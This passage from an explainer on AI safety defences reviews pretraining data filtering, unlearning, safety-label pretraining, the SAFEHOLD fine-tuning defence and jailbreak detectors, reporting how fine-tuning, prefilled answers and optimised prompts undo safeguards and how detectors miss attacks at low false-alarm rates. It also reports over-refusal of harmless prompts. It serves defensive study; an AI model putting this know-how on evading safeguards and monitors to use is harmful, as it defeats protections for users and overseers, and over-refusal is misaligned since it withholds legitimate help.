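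Rathi and Radford found that removing a model's knowledge of a subject need not stop it from recognising that subject or learning to refuse questions about it. After filtering, a probe could still separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

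Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model learns to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than recognising harm. Consistent with this, probes on filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could refuse all questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, but would be poor at answering questions about one part of that subject while refusing those about another.

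### Unlearning and suppression

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge after pretraining. A common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), trains the model to shift its activations on the unwanted subject towards a random vector while keeping its activations on other text close to the originals. RMU takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but it is easier to undo. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, reversing RMU took one-thirteenth as many fine-tuning tokens as reversing token filtering. Orgad and colleagues' pruning of the weights behind harmful answers was also easy to undo, since 30 examples largely restored those answers.

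In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the suppression into pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. Losses are relative to an unfiltered model, and a higher loss means the model gives the correct answers less probability.

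| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions | Rise in loss on biology questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU appears to remove the most medical knowledge before fine-tuning, but undoing it takes only about 50% more fine-tuning than undoing document filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining takes about 20 times more than document filtering to undo. Testing the models only by asking them questions would therefore give the wrong ranking of these defences for anyone planning to release the weights. Suppression also made the models worse at biology, though by less than token filtering or RMU did.

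Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of this model's pretraining text. These token counts are also far below the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, partly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi counted a defence as undone once the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model can get better at this by learning the papers' style and vocabulary, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. The ratios between methods are therefore more informative than the token counts, though how either would change for a much larger model is uncertain.

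*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to models of biological sequences. It cites earlier work in which fine-tuning the genome model Evo 2 on the viral genomes missing from its training data improved some of its capabilities that have both beneficial and harmful uses.

### Harmful conclusions from safe data

A filter can also miss knowledge that the model works out for itself. Li and colleagues showed this in an artificial medical world where drugs cause good or bad outcomes. The model is allowed to say that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but it is not allowed to tell a user which drug would cause heart failure in someone else.

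The researchers removed every example of the second kind from a small model's training data and trained it to refuse such questions. But the model still learned enough from the side effects to answer them. It gave the harmful information in up to 30.6% of cases when an attacker fixed the start of its answer, and in 43.2% after fine-tuning on harmless examples.

Removing every mention of bad outcomes brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from about 73% to 54%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because some permitted questions were about side effects.

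### Adding safety judgements to pretraining

Li and colleagues instead keep more of the data and train the model to classify it as safe or unsafe. In safety reflection pretraining, a small classifier processes each document in passages of up to about 100 words and inserts a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each passage. A marker that ends the text follows each "unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there. The researchers added the same labels to the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. When the trained model answers a question, it labels the request and then each part of its answer.

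This improves recognition and links it to stopping. The check recurs throughout the answer, so the model has more than one chance to refuse. The next table shows the share of harmful requests that 1.7-billion-parameter models answered under attack, by which training stages included the verdicts.

| Verdicts included in | Start of answer fixed | Optimised text added (AdvBench) | Optimised text added (DirectHarm4) |
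|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Training on verdicts only in fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, while using them only in pretraining gave no protection. Adding them to pretraining as well as fine-tuning removed between two fifths and four fifths of what was left. This seems to have helped by making the model better at recognizing unsafe responses. The model trained on verdicts at both stages identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model trained on verdicts only in fine-tuning. It also flagged slightly more safe responses by mistake.

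Performance in ordinary use changed little. The average score on six general benchmarks was 46.8%, compared with 47.6% for the standard model, and a judge rated 96% of answers to ordinary requests as helpful, compared with 93.7%. Those requests came from a general collection, so they are a weak test of whether the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

When the provider mixed 30 of its own examples into the attacker's harmful fine-tuning data and made every answer begin with a verdict, the fine-tuned model answered 7.0% of harmful requests, compared with 79.5% without those two measures. The method could therefore help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but it offers little protection once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker then controls the fine-tuning.

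### Keeping refusal intact during fine-tuning

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* presents SAFEHOLD, a defence for such fine-tuning services. SAFEHOLD addresses the gap that fine-tuning creates between recognising harmful requests and refusing them. After training on 300 harmful examples, three code models answered 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one benchmark. Probes trained on the same models could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers.

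The researchers also found that a refusal at the start of an answer often didn't last. In one fine-tuned model, 32 requests had a probability of at least 0.9 of beginning with a refusal, yet 22 of the answers went on to give harmful content. SAFEHOLD therefore protects both the opening and the rest of the refusal. At every update, the provider minimises

$$L=L_{\text{customer}}+0.6\,L_{\text{opening}}+L_{\text{refusal}}$$

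where $L_{\text{customer}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The other two terms use eight harmful prompts that the provider chose in advance. $L_{\text{opening}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model's probabilities for the first token of its answer and the original model's. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ trains the model to produce a complete refusal. The provider doesn't have to work out which of the customer's examples are harmful.

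Across five models and three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, attacks succeeded an average of 95.1% of the time after harmful fine-tuning without a defence, and 23.1% with SAFEHOLD. The original models had averaged 52.0%, so SAFEHOLD also taught them to refuse requests they used to answer. Protecting only the opening gave a rate of 71.9%, and training only on the refusal gave 43.3%.

The defended models handled benign requests no worse than the original models in these tests. They refused 2.7% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 4.3% for the originals, and solved 48.4% of ordinary programming problems, up from 42.0%.

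Some models remained much less safe than the average suggests. Mistral 7B still answered between 32% and 45% of the harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. The results also depend strongly on how the terms are weighted. For DeepSeek-Coder, the average success rate was 34.8% with the standard weight on $L_{\text{refusal}}$, 69.7% with half that weight and 59.2% with double. The harmful training data came from existing collections, so the tests didn't include an attacker who designed data to defeat SAFEHOLD. Someone who trains the model on their own computer can omit the two protective terms.

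### Blocking answers from outside the model

A detector outside the model can block a harmful answer even when the model would have given it. The detector may be a separate classifier that reads the request or the answer, or it may read the model's activations, as Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard does. Either way, the whole system acts on recognition, so the model itself no longer has to connect recognition to refusal. If the detector blocks a share $d$ of the harmful answers, the share of attempts that succeed becomes

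$$(1-d)\,\big[u\,a_u+(1-u)\,a_r\big]$$

The value of $d$ depends on which harmful answers the model gives. In the earlier example, 690 of 1,000 attempts succeeded without coherence and 270 with it. A detector that catches 40% of harmful answers regardless of type cuts these figures to 414 and 162. But if the detector relies on the same internal signal as the model, it will miss all 270, because that signal is absent for those requests. A detector therefore adds most to a coherent model when it recognises harm that the model misses.

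In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones at each layer of a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal mechanism had already been disabled. They then made the model skip the layers where a new prompt looked most like a jailbreak. This stopped 78% of the jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. A model without working refusals can therefore still contain information that helps block jailbreaks, but a service that disrupted 6% of harmless requests would annoy many users.

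Companies already use detectors, such as the constitutional classifiers Anthropic announced in 2025, to protect models whose weights they keep private. O'Brien and colleagues expect safeguards of this kind to reduce the success of prompt attacks significantly but not stop all of them. Rathi and Radford are more pessimistic and write that jailbreaks that need few resources have defeated even these defences. Both papers mention these safeguards only briefly, while arguing for data filtering, and neither measures how often the classifiers fail.

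### Detectors on real traffic

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how well internal detectors work when false alarms have to be rare. They tested four detectors on four open chat models, using twelve families of published jailbreaks. They also tested a simpler filter that uses only the text and flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability.

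A detector scores each prompt, and its operator blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. To allow 5% false alarms, the operator can score 200 harmless prompts and set the threshold so that ten of them exceed it. This works only if those prompts resemble what users will send. When Tehabsim and colleagues used curated instructions to set a linear probe's threshold for 5% false alarms, the probe flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts from real users. Resetting the threshold on real traffic largely fixed the false alarms, but the probe's detection rate fell from 77–95% to 40–71%.

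The table shows the ranges across the four chat models, with thresholds set on real traffic. The detection rates are averages over the twelve jailbreak families.

| Detector | AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK (position among known examples, layer by layer) | 0.91–0.96 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| GradSafe (similarity of gradients) | 0.79–0.95 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
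| HiddenDetect (refusal-related activations) | 0.59–0.93 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Linear probe | 0.88–0.95 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| Improbable text | 0.52–0.60 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of the attacks on average, even though some had an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would block far too many harmless requests. A small change in the false-alarm rate can also come with a large change in the share of attacks caught. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one family of attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of the attacks in that family when it flagged 7.6%. The researchers had to adapt some detectors to models that the detectors weren't built for, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

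Bailey and colleagues' probes did much better at the same false-alarm rate, but the best of them used the model's answer, whereas these detectors used only the prompt. The choice of harmless examples could also explain some of the difference. For a company that can accept the delay, checking the answer as it appears looks like the better option.

Adding examples of a missed attack doesn't always improve detection. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with examples of an attack it had missed. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

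Combining detectors that rely on different evidence is more promising. The filter for improbable text performed poorly overall, but on three of the four models it caught every example of an attack that the internal detectors almost always missed at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, a combined system would have to divide its allowed false alarms between the detectors, and fluent attacks would still get past this filter.

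The detection rates count attack prompts, many of which might have produced nothing useful. When the researchers read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. But none of the attackers tried to fool the detectors, as the attackers in Bailey and colleagues' study did. A company that relies on an internal detector therefore has to expect its detection rate to fall once people start trying to evade it.
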